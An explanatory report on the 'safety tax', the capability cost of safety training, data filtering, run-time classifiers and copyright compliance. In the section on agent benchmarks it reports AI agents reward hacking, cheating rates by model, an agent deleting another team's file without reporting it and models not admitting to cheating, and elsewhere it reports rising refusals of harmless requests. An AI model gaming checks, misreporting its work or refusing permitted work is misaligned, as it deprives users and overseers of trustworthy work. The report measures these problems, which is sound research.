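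They conclude that there seems to be "an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety in this kind of pipeline. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, draws a more cautious conclusion from the wider literature. Studies of the tax measure different things under particular conditions. Together they are a reason to measure safety and ability jointly, but they don't establish that a loss is unavoidable.

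It is also unclear from accuracy scores alone what the DirectRefusal models lost. Their training consisted of 1,000 demonstrations of thinking for one sentence and then stopping. They may have learned to think briefly about everything, in which case their mathematical knowledge could be intact but unused. The DeepSeek model's fall to 40.4% on GPQA fits this explanation, because Qwen-32B-Instruct, which had never learned to reason at length, got exactly the same score.

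### What the methods of 2026 recover

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, follow up on the suspicion about SafeChain and the DeepSeek model. They hypothesize that most of the damage comes from training a model on text it would not have written itself. They therefore ask the model to restate each safety example in its own words, first the reasoning and then the answer. If a restatement exceeds 5,000 tokens or contains comments about the task, they use the original text. They then train the model on the resulting examples in the ordinary way.

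The method was tested on s1.1-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the main model in *Safety Tax*. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks.

| Safety dataset | Reasoning after plain training | Reasoning after training on restated data | Share of the loss recovered | Safe answers, plain and restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 77% | 99.5%, 96.3% |
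| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 20% | 98.4%, 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 58% | 98.4%, 98.4% |

The recovery is large for two datasets and small for the third, and even the best result is 9 points below the starting model. With DirectRefusal, the model may have recovered some ability by becoming less safe. Its share of safe answers fell from 98.8% to 91.2% on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick models into harmful answers. The R1-ACT result is easier to interpret because average safety did not change. Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, which suggests that it already recognised them.

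Sun and colleagues' training method, SAVeR², starts with a warm-up on 100 examples, then uses reinforcement learning with four rewards on harmful prompts. The model earns them for assessing the request's safety in its reasoning, keeping both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, making the two agree, and offering something useful when it refuses. The same training run includes mathematics, programming and general-knowledge problems.

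The most original part deals with conflicts between the two goals. At each step, the procedure calculates one small change to the parameters that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the inner product ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ is negative, the safety change would make reasoning worse, and SAVeR² removes the part responsible:

g̃_s = g_s − (⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / ‖g_r‖²)·g_r

Suppose a model had only two parameters, with g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the corrected safety change is (0, 2), which still improves safety but no longer undoes the reasoning change. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely small steps. Each real step can do a little harm, and Sun and colleagues prove a limit on the total harm that depends on the squares of the step sizes.

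They applied the method to three models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and compared it with five other safety training methods. "Ability" in the next table is the average score on two mathematics benchmarks, two programming benchmarks and MMLU.

| Model size | Ability before | After SAVeR² | After the five other methods | Safety before and after SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 43.5 to 46.0 | 31.0, 82.7 |
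| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 60.0 to 63.5 | 44.0, 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 64.4 to 72.6 | 60.8, 94.3 |

(The paper prints 65.80 for the 14-billion model's safety beforehand, but the eight scores behind it average 60.80.)

The tax, as the paper defines it, is 0.7 points for the middle model and zero for the other two. These figures are based on averages, and some individual scores fell further. The 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3 points on MMLU. Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, while the share of its reasoning that passed a safety test rose from 38% to 73%. They don't report mathematics or programming scores alongside those results.

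A zero in this table can hide a loss from safety training, because SAVeR² also trains the model on mathematics and programming. If that practice alone would have raised the 14-billion-parameter model to 76, the safety training lowered its score by about 2 points. Sun and colleagues use the right comparison in their theory, where they define the tax at each step against an update for reasoning alone, but their main results compare the trained model with the original one. When they left out the reasoning problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH-500 and from 33.7% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. Leaving out only the correction for conflicts also gave 90.6% on MATH-500, with 32.5% on LiveCodeBench.

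In a separate test, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 4.7% before safety training to 22.3% after SAVeR², a loss of helpfulness that none of the five ability benchmarks would detect.

Other researchers have reported small losses with related techniques. Young describes a 2026 method from Niu and colleagues that restricts safety training to changes meant to preserve general abilities. It lowers scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks and by up to 2.67% on mathematics and programming. Mou and colleagues (2025) kept losses within about 1% by letting safety training adjust only a small add-on to the model's parameters.

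### Why the estimates differ so much

In two of these studies, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same safety dataset, STAR-1, but found very different losses in accuracy on MATH500. Xie and colleagues found a drop from 81.4% to 54.3%, about eleven times as large as the drop Sun and colleagues found, from 92.8% to 90.4%.

Because the models and test conditions differed, it isn't possible to say exactly where the factor of eleven comes from. Training settings are an obvious possible cause. Xie and colleagues used the same learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵) and number of passes through the data (five) as *Safety Tax*, and they adjusted every parameter in the model. The learning rate determines how far the parameters move at each step, and theirs is fairly high for a finished model. A developer that cared about reasoning would try gentler settings and stop once the model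 was safe enough. A method that recovers 30 points from a poorly tuned baseline might recover far fewer if the baseline were well tuned.

Test conditions also affect scores. Xie and colleagues allowed each model 5,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. Before any safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4%. Many of s1.1-7B's answers probably hit the token limit, since learning to reason is unlikely to have destroyed half of the model's knowledge.

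The loss of ability also seems to depend on the training method. *Safety Tax* used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model copies example answers, and Huang and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The SAVeR² study included two standard forms of reinforcement learning for comparison, with a single reward for safe answers. They lowered average ability by about 1 point at 14 billion parameters and by 3 to 4 points at 7 billion, far less than the 31 points that s1.1-32B lost with DirectRefusal.

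Unlike these experimenters, commercial developers also have far more than 1,000 safety examples, including borderline requests that the model should answer, and can return to earlier stages of training if something breaks. The experiments used open models whose developers had already finished training them, and most of these models had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. A skill learned by imitation may be easier to overwrite, although no experiment here tests that directly. I therefore think the 31-point loss shows what careless safety training can do to an open reasoning model. The losses of 0 to 4 points are a better guide to what competent training does, although none of these losses was measured on a leading commercial model.

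### A geometric account

Young offers a theory of why some abilities might suffer more than others. While a model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with d dimensions. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to a direction in this space, and that each ability does too. Safety training moves the point by some amount, up to a budget B. Let α be the angle between the safety direction and the direction of one ability, ΔS the gain in safety, and ΔC the change in the ability. The largest possible gain in safety is

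ΔS = ΔC·cos α + sin α·√(B² − ΔC²)

If the directions are at right angles, cos α is 0 and sin α is 1. The full budget can then go to safety (ΔS = B) without changing the ability.

At an angle of 120 degrees with B = 1, the two goals partly conflict. Moving straight in the safety direction gains 1 unit of safety and loses 0.5 units of ability. A developer who accepts no loss of ability (ΔC = 0) can still gain sin 120° = 0.87 units of safety, so giving up 13% of the safety gain avoids the entire loss. If real models behave similarly, a badly chosen training method could cause a large loss of ability that a slightly different one would avoid, which fits the experiments with restated data and corrected gradients.

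Young defines the "tax rate" for a single ability as τ = cos² α. This measures how strongly safety and the ability are linked, but not whether they rise together, because squaring removes the sign of cos α. For example, τ is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but moving straight towards safety raises the ability by 0.5 at 60 degrees and lowers it by 0.5 at 120. Young's claim that any gain in safety requires a loss of capability at τ = 1 is therefore only half right. At an angle of zero, τ is also 1, but the formula reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and ability rise together.

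The theory also predicts that part of the tax rate shrinks as models grow. A model has to fit many features into a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated ones overlap by accident. If m abilities overlap with safety only in this way, together they add about m/d to the tax rate, where d is the number of dimensions. For 40 such abilities, that would be 4% in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 1% in one with 4,000. Arithmetic and translation should overlap with safety only by accident. Other overlaps come from the subject itself and would remain at any model size. Young's examples are chemistry, since the same knowledge is used to make medicines and poisons, and persuasive writing, which draws on the same skills as manipulation.

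Young reports no experiments, and says that the existing findings would fit any theory in which the degree of conflict can vary. Young cites *Safety Tax* as showing that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, but its three benchmarks all test reasoning, so it doesn't compare reasoning with anything else. The theory also describes small changes to a model, whereas the collapse after DirectRefusal was large. The theory's most useful prediction, which would be fairly easy to check, is that researchers could measure the angles before safety training and forecast which abilities will decline.

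There is still little evidence on how these effects vary with model size. Canale measured how much training a model needs to reach a fixed safety target, not how much ability it loses. In a reanalysis of data on small text classifiers, the compute needed to resist most attacks grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much compute. For Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, and the effort needed to correct risky stated attitudes grew as N^0.48. All of these requirements grew more slowly than model size, so safety training would take up a shrinking share of the budget as models get larger. However, the effort grew faster among the larger Qwen models, and their results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were inconclusive.

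### Training safety and ability together

In the experiments so far, safety training came after the model had learned to reason. Microsoft AI's announcement of MAI-Thinking-1 describes a different approach. The company says it trained safety with the same reinforcement learning infrastructure as capability, so that safety rewards belong to "the same hill-climbing loop". A reader could easily take this to mean that the model learned mathematics and safety at the same time.

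The technical report describes a more complicated process, in which Microsoft trained separate specialist models for helpfulness and safety, science, and programming, then trained a single model on their answers. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples in this stage but only 2% of the tokens, because reasoning about mathematics and code takes many more tokens. The final stage was a light round of reinforcement learning for safety, unnecessary refusals and style, so Microsoft again applied safety training to a model that could already reason.

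According to Microsoft AI, its model's performance on complex reasoning tasks slowly declined during that stage unless the training mix kept a small share of science and programming problems and allowed very long answers. The company doesn't say how large the decline was or whether the remedy removed all of it. Still, this is valuable evidence because it comes from a developer training a large commercial model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI used a similar remedy when it mixed pre-training text into InstructGPT's training, as did Sun and colleagues when they mixed in reasoning problems. All three cases fit the idea that much of the capability loss is forgetting.

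The helpfulness and safety specialist learned two competing goals together. Its training data included harmful requests to refuse and borderline ones to answer, and the reward penalised both harmful answers and needless refusals. Microsoft gave the lowest possible reward to any answer that broke its safety policy, however good it was otherwise. Averaging the safety and quality scores could have given a well-written harmful answer a decent reward. In a check of sample answers, 87.8% of those that broke the policy still received at least 3 out of 5 from the model that predicts human preferences.

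None of this yields an estimate of the capability cost, because Microsoft has published no comparison with a version trained without the safety data.

### The case for a negative tax

Some researchers think the tax can be negative, meaning that alignment makes a model more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a forum post from 2024, points out that GPT-4 is far more useful than GPT-4-base, the version without alignment training. Every major developer has adopted RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment, presumably because it makes their products better. The post's other main example is OpenAI's o1, which it says improved in both reasoning and resistance to misuse because training rewarded individual steps of its reasoning.

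Bai and colleagues had given a reason to expect this, in a passage the post quotes: "Behaving in an aligned fashion is just another capability". Larger models learn most skills more easily and forget less, so they should also add good behaviour to their existing skills more easily. In Young's geometry, this corresponds to an angle below 90 degrees.

The main difficulty is the choice of baseline, as it was with InstructGPT. Following instructions is itself an ability, which Microsoft AI calls a "core capability" of language models. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4-base therefore combines the large gain from instruction-following with any loss from refusals. A commenter on the post makes the same objection, doubting that RLHF would make the model any less capable if raters were told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm.

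Bai and colleagues' results hint that much of the bonus does come from instruction-following. Their large models improved on tests without solved examples but only stayed level on tests with them. Solved examples show a model what the task is, and a model trained to follow instructions needs that help less. The large models' gain therefore looks more like a better understanding of the task than new knowledge or skill. It is still a real gain for users, who rarely supply solved examples.

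Another commenter asks what else the money could buy. If a developer spends $1 million on alignment and the model improves by 2 points, but the same sum would have bought 5 points through ordinary capability work, then the developer has given up 3 points even though the score went up. The post's reply is that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain abilities. That is possible, and the early success of RLHF is a fair example, but it has to be shown for each technique.

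Capability appears to be a weak predictor of how safely a model behaves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, initially found that more capable models misbehaved less, with a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misaligned behaviour across 21 models. After the audit added 19 more models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, and among the new models alone it was 0.07. Safety scores also varied widely among models with similar capability scores, from 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.70 for xAI's Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. These comparisons across companies don't isolate the effect of safety training on any one model, but they are evidence against the idea that safety comes automatically with capability, and they suggest that developers' training choices matter a great deal.

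## The cost of filters, refusals and obeying the rules of a test

A developer can also make a model safer without training it to behave differently. Deleting dangerous material from the training data keeps the model from acquiring the related ability. A classifier that checks requests and answers leaves the ability in the model but keeps most users from reaching it, and requires some extra computation for every request.

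Switching off a safeguard lets an evaluator measure the abilities it hid, but abilities removed from the model are missing from every test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, switched off the cybersecurity safeguards of three OpenAI models before testing them on a simulated company network. AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results therefore don't describe the models as the public can use them. A model can have two correct scores, one with its safeguards off and one for the product the public uses.

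### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used an ablation to measure the effect of filtering training data. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full text and others on a version without documents that touched on biological weapons. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to make up the difference.

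The filter began with a list of keywords, which a language model had extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. About 8.4% of the pre-training documents contained at least two of the keywords. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues deleted all of these. For the last 50 billion tokens, a milder version also used a small classifier to check whether each flagged document really concerned the dangerous subjects. The keywords alone removed 9.4% of the documents in that last portion, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5.0%. Nearly half of what the strict filter deleted there was probably harmless, so a more precise filter could avoid some of the capability loss.

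O'Brien and colleagues then tested the targeted knowledge with expert-written questions. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't see the answer options. The filtered models also regained little of the knowledge during long further training, which suggests that it was absent, not just suppressed. They showed no loss on general tests, including most of MMLU and tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

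The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. For a $50 million training run, that would be about $415,000. The share should be smaller for larger models, because checking a token takes the same compute whatever model later trains on it. MAI-Thinking-1 uses about five times as many parameters per token as these models, so the same filter would use about 0.16% of its training compute.

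The finding of no general loss does not cover virology or medical genetics. O'Brien and colleagues left those subjects out of their general tests because they overlap with the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. A vaccine researcher might find the filtered model much worse, and the general scores would not show it.

The models were also small, trained with less than 1/250 of the compute of MAI-Thinking-1's main run. If a filter makes a subject unlearnable, the compute multiplier for text on that subject grows with scale. That growth could matter a lot to a developer that sells a model to biologists, though it would hardly matter to one that cares mostly about code and mathematics.

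Some of the lost usefulness is recoverable. The filtered models could still answer questions about a biology passage when given the passage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a database and give its model access to it only for trusted users. The company would then control access to the knowledge, much as it does with a classifier, but the model itself would not contain it.

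There is little other public evidence. O'Brien and colleagues mention concurrent experiments on models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They also note that several leading developers had said they filter harmful content from pre-training data, but that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

### What run-time classifiers cost

Anthropic has published the most useful figures on classifiers. Its "constitutional classifiers" screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial conversations generated from a written set of rules, the "constitution".

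*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that the classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, a tax of about 24% in Leike's terms. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

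A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that general design with three newer ones.

| Design | Compute (earlier design = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: one classifier for requests, another for answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier for everything, a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% |
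| A probe for everything, a larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The third design saves compute because the small classifier checks every conversation and sends only about 10% to the larger one. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the larger one, so the average compute per conversation is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of using the larger classifier on everything. Newer models and better software account for the rest of the saving.

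The probe in the fourth design is a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes while writing an answer. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, such a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier.

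Cunningham and colleagues say the final system uses about 40 times less compute, but they are comparing it with the second design, which used the most. It uses about 29 times less than the earlier design. If the earlier design still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run a model, the final one would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, since both the classifiers and the models they protect have changed.

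In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the new design cut refusals by only about a third, from 0.073% of requests to 0.05%. They also set the 0.05% against the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests an almost eightfold improvement, but the rest of that difference presumably comes from other changes, such as stricter or looser thresholds and different traffic. The rates include any requests that the classifiers were right to refuse, so the share of wrongly refused requests is lower still.

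The average refusal rate over all traffic can be far lower than the rate for the people most affected. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. Suppose one request in 200 concerns the relevant kinds of chemistry and biology, and all the refusals fall on those requests. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean a rate of 10% for the scientists who send them. Classifiers that cover more subjects also intervene more often. Fable 5's, for example, intervene in up to 5% of sessions.

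### How refusals enter a score

Most benchmarks give no credit for a refusal, even if the model could have answered the question. At the refusal rates in Anthropic's trial, this would hardly affect scores. But a benchmark of graduate-level science contains far more chemistry and biology than ordinary traffic does, so refusals could be more common on it.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model refuses 3% of them. It gets 80% of the other 970 right, which is 776 correct answers and a score of 77.6%. If it would also have got 80% of the 30 refused questions right, it would have scored 80% without refusals, or 2.4 points more. A weaker rival that refuses nothing and scores 79% would then appear to lead by 1.4 points.

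More generally, let r be the share of questions the model refuses, a its accuracy on the questions it answers, and b the accuracy it would have had on the refused ones. Then

reported score = (1 − r)·a

score without refusals = (1 − r)·a + r·b

so the loss is r·b. With a 3% refusal rate, it can't exceed 3 points. It could be much smaller, because a model that refuses the hardest questions gives up little. If b were 50%, for example, the loss would be 1.5 points.

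Leaving refused questions out of the score is a common-sense correction, but it assumes that b equals a. In the example, the correction gives 80%, but if b were 50%, the model would have scored 79.1% without refusals. An evaluator who can run the model with its safeguards off doesn't need this assumption.

Refusals distort comparisons most when models score near the top of a benchmark. A model that refuses 3% of questions and answers 98% of the rest correctly will score 95.1%. It appears to make 4.9 mistakes per hundred questions, but three of those are refusals, so its error rate looks about two and a half times higher than it is.

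Passing a question to a weaker model, as Fable does, lowers the score less than refusing it. If the weaker model got 60% of the 30 questions right, the total would be 776 + 18 = 794 correct answers, or 79.4%, a loss of 0.6 points.

### When the model that cheats scores higher

Scores can also be too high. Many tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) rely on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes certain tests. An agent can satisfy the check without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking, and get the same credit as one that does the work.

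In a hypothetical example, one model follows the rules of a test and solves 60 of 100 tasks. Another solves 50 within the rules and cheats on 20 more. Which model scores higher depends on how the evaluator treats the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Obedient model | Cheating model |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | 70% |
| Leave them out | 60% | 62.5% |
| Count them as failures | 60% | 50% |

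Leaving out the cheating runs still ranks the wrong model first, because it removes 20 tasks that the rival couldn't do. Counting them as failures is the safest rule for a test of honest ability, and METR has generally scored detected cheating this way. This rule may be slightly too harsh, since a model can cheat on a task that it could have solved. For example, if the rival could have solved half of the 20 tasks honestly, its true ability would be 60%, the same as the obedient model's.

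The rule only works for cheating that the evaluator detects, and asking the model whether it cheated is a poor way to detect it. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they may have misunderstood what the task allowed.

Cheating rates differ greatly between models. The security startup Gray Swan tested 20 models for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that it launched in December 2026. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

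| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would have a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for the difference between 4.1% and 62.8%. The rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing who developed a model is little help in estimating how much cheating has inflated its score.

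Subtracting these rates from benchmark scores would be a mistake. Gray Swan's definition includes tampering with the scorer, but it also includes crossing a boundary and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. That is bad behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the same model would fool the checks in a programming benchmark.

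The amount of cheating also depends on the test. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule to take a shortcut. In its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The difference between the two OpenAI models is small enough to be due to chance. Forkast reported that METR, which looked for models exploiting bugs in its evaluation, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested before.

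Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models working in teams. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. In a different experiment, with networks of 256 agents, only 2% of those without a cheating neighbour cheated. A benchmark's wording and set-up can therefore affect how large an advantage a less scrupulous model gets.

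According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI found that cheating depends substantially on how a developer trains its model, including the alignment training, not just on the model's capability. Alignment training that makes a model obey the rules can therefore lower its score on a carelessly scored benchmark. Comparing the model's scores before and after that training would then show a safety tax, even if the model had lost no ability.

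### Failing a task instead of working around a rule

In September 2026 Microsoft proposed making this kind of obedience a formal requirement for its own models. Microsoft AI opened a draft of the rules, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, to public consultation. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The draft also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026).

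Suppose that 5 of 100 office tasks require opening files that the agent has no permission to open. A model that followed the code would report that it couldn't complete them. A rival model that bypassed the permissions could score up to 5 points more if the benchmark checked only the final result. On a benchmark that counted such workarounds as failures, the same rule would have no capability cost.

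Outside a benchmark, the cost depends on whether the rule was a good one. If the files were confidential, the customer loses nothing of value. If someone set the permissions wrongly, a person has to correct them and restart the task, which takes time. The loss would be greater with a model that gave up too quickly. Microsoft AI has said that its models must not refuse legitimate requests "under the guise of safety and compliance", so it presumably wants them to look for a permitted route before refusing.

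Nobody has published an estimate of how much capability Microsoft's models lose to these constraints. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the company had not yet used its draft code of conduct in training when it published the draft, and that it intends the code to guide development from 2027. The code therefore can't explain any of MAI-Thinking-1's deficit against Kimi K2.6 in June.

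OpenAI's results suggest that a model can obey the rules of a test without losing much capability. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, and it also solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built. But OpenAI hasn't released a comparison with a version of Astra trained without regard to cheating, which might have been more capable.

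## What developers lose by respecting copyright, opt-outs and privacy

Developers also leave harmless text out of training because its owner objects, its licence doesn't allow the use, or it contains someone's private information. Such text covers every subject, so it is hard to predict which abilities will suffer.

### How developers exclude text

Many site owners use robots.txt to block AI companies' crawlers. A crawler that obeys the file checks it when it visits, but many training datasets draw on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. A site that blocks crawlers today may have allowed them ten years ago, and its old pages are still in the archive. To respect the owner's current wishes, a developer has to apply today's robots.txt to old pages as well.

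A licence filter is much stricter than an opt-out rule, which lets a developer use any page whose owner hasn't objected. The filter allows only text that is out of copyright or whose owner has given permission. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) accepted licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, and rejected those that forbid commercial use. They also dropped several sources because people often repost copyrighted work under licences they have no right to grant.

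A developer that refuses to download books from pirate libraries can pay to buy or license those that are for sale, but it loses any capability the others would have added. Limits on user data, such as Microsoft's opt-in rule, are much harder to study from outside, because only the companies that hold the data could train one model with it and another without it.

With differential privacy, the developer keeps the sensitive text but adds noise during training, so that no single passage can noticeably affect the model.

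### The data compliance gap

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of opt-outs. It defines the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and an otherwise identical model trained without the pages whose owners have opted out. The gap is therefore close to the capability a developer loses by obeying robots.txt.

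They measured it in two settings. In the first, they trained both models from scratch, which is exact but expensive. In the second, they took a model trained only on compliant text and gave it a final stage of training, either on more compliant text or on a mix that included blocked pages. This is cheaper, and it also simulates a developer obtaining the rights to some text late in a project.

For the first setting, Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Excluding content that robots.txt files disallowed as of January 2025 removed 8% of its tokens. Fan and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The training data for a third model also excluded 1,158 news publishers, which removed roughly another 4% of tokens.

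| Test | Score from guessing | Opt-outs ignored | Opt-outs respected | Opt-outs respected, no news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| CommonSenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| MMLU | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Social IQA | 33 | 40.4 | 41.5 | 40.5 |
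| HellaSwag | 25 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Lambada | near 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 | 37.2 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Average without Winogrande | | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |

(The paper prints 42.6 as the last model's average, but its ten scores average 42.8.)

On average, the model that respected opt-outs did slightly better, but it did slightly worse without Winogrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns with two possible answers to each question. Removing the news publishers as well brought the average without Winogrande back up to 41.4. Deleting more text is unlikely to have made the model smarter, so differences of 0.3 points are probably noise.

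Several of the tests also couldn't have detected a loss. All three models scored close to chance on CommonSenseQA and little better on OpenBookQA. The result is good evidence against a large general loss at this scale, but it can't rule out a small one.

On more specific tests, the compliant model was noticeably worse at answering questions based on tables, lists and databases, and at rejecting false claims written to mislead language models. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables and lists are common on the scientific and biomedical sites that block crawlers.

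Medicine stood out in the second setting too. The model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of compliant text, then on another 100 billion with or without pages from blocked medical sites such as WebMD and BioMed Central. Including the medical pages raised its score from 61.4% to 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research, and from 44.5% to 46.9% on a set of public health and science claims. Blocked mathematics and science pages, added in place of the medical ones, raised the score on the claims by 1.1 points, so perhaps half of the 2.4-point gain is noise. In a shorter experiment with 100 billion tokens in total, the medical pages lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4 points and raised the score on the claims by 0.6 points.

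More surprisingly, the model trained without news publishers did no worse, even on questions about political claims and facts that change over time. This is probably because other sites had copied the articles. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words or word fragments with a *New York Times* article, and respecting opt-outs lowered this only to 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were reposts on sites that don't block crawlers. The data compliance gap therefore measures what a developer loses by obeying robots.txt, which is less than it would lose by doing without the text altogether. If publishers got the copies removed, developers would lose more by obeying robots.txt.

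### Training only on openly licensed text

Early attempts to train models only on openly licensed text were limited by its lack of variety. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) collected 228 billion tokens of public-domain and permissively licensed text. The collection was rich in code, law and science but had only 2.9 billion tokens of books, compared with 47.1 billion in the Pile, a standard collection at the time. Their 1.3-billion-parameter models were competitive with a similar model trained on the Pile at predicting the kinds of text they had been trained on, but did worse on other kinds.

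Min and colleagues closed 90% of that gap by having the model retrieve text from a searchable store while in use. This shows that a model can benefit from text without training on it, which lets a developer delete a work as soon as its owner objects. But the store could hold copyrighted books and news, so the 90% figure is not an estimate of what a developer would lose without them.

Two years later, Kandpal and colleagues released the Common Pile, about nine times as large in bytes. They drew on 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, open-source code and transcripts of YouTube videos. To judge its quality, they trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections.

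| Training collection | Average | HellaSwag | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues' licensed text | 37.3 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.5 |
| Filtered Common Pile | 40.8 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.5 |
| OSCAR (unlicensed web text, lightly filtered) | 40.9 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 27.6 |
| FineWeb (unlicensed web text, carefully filtered) | 43.7 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 29.1 |

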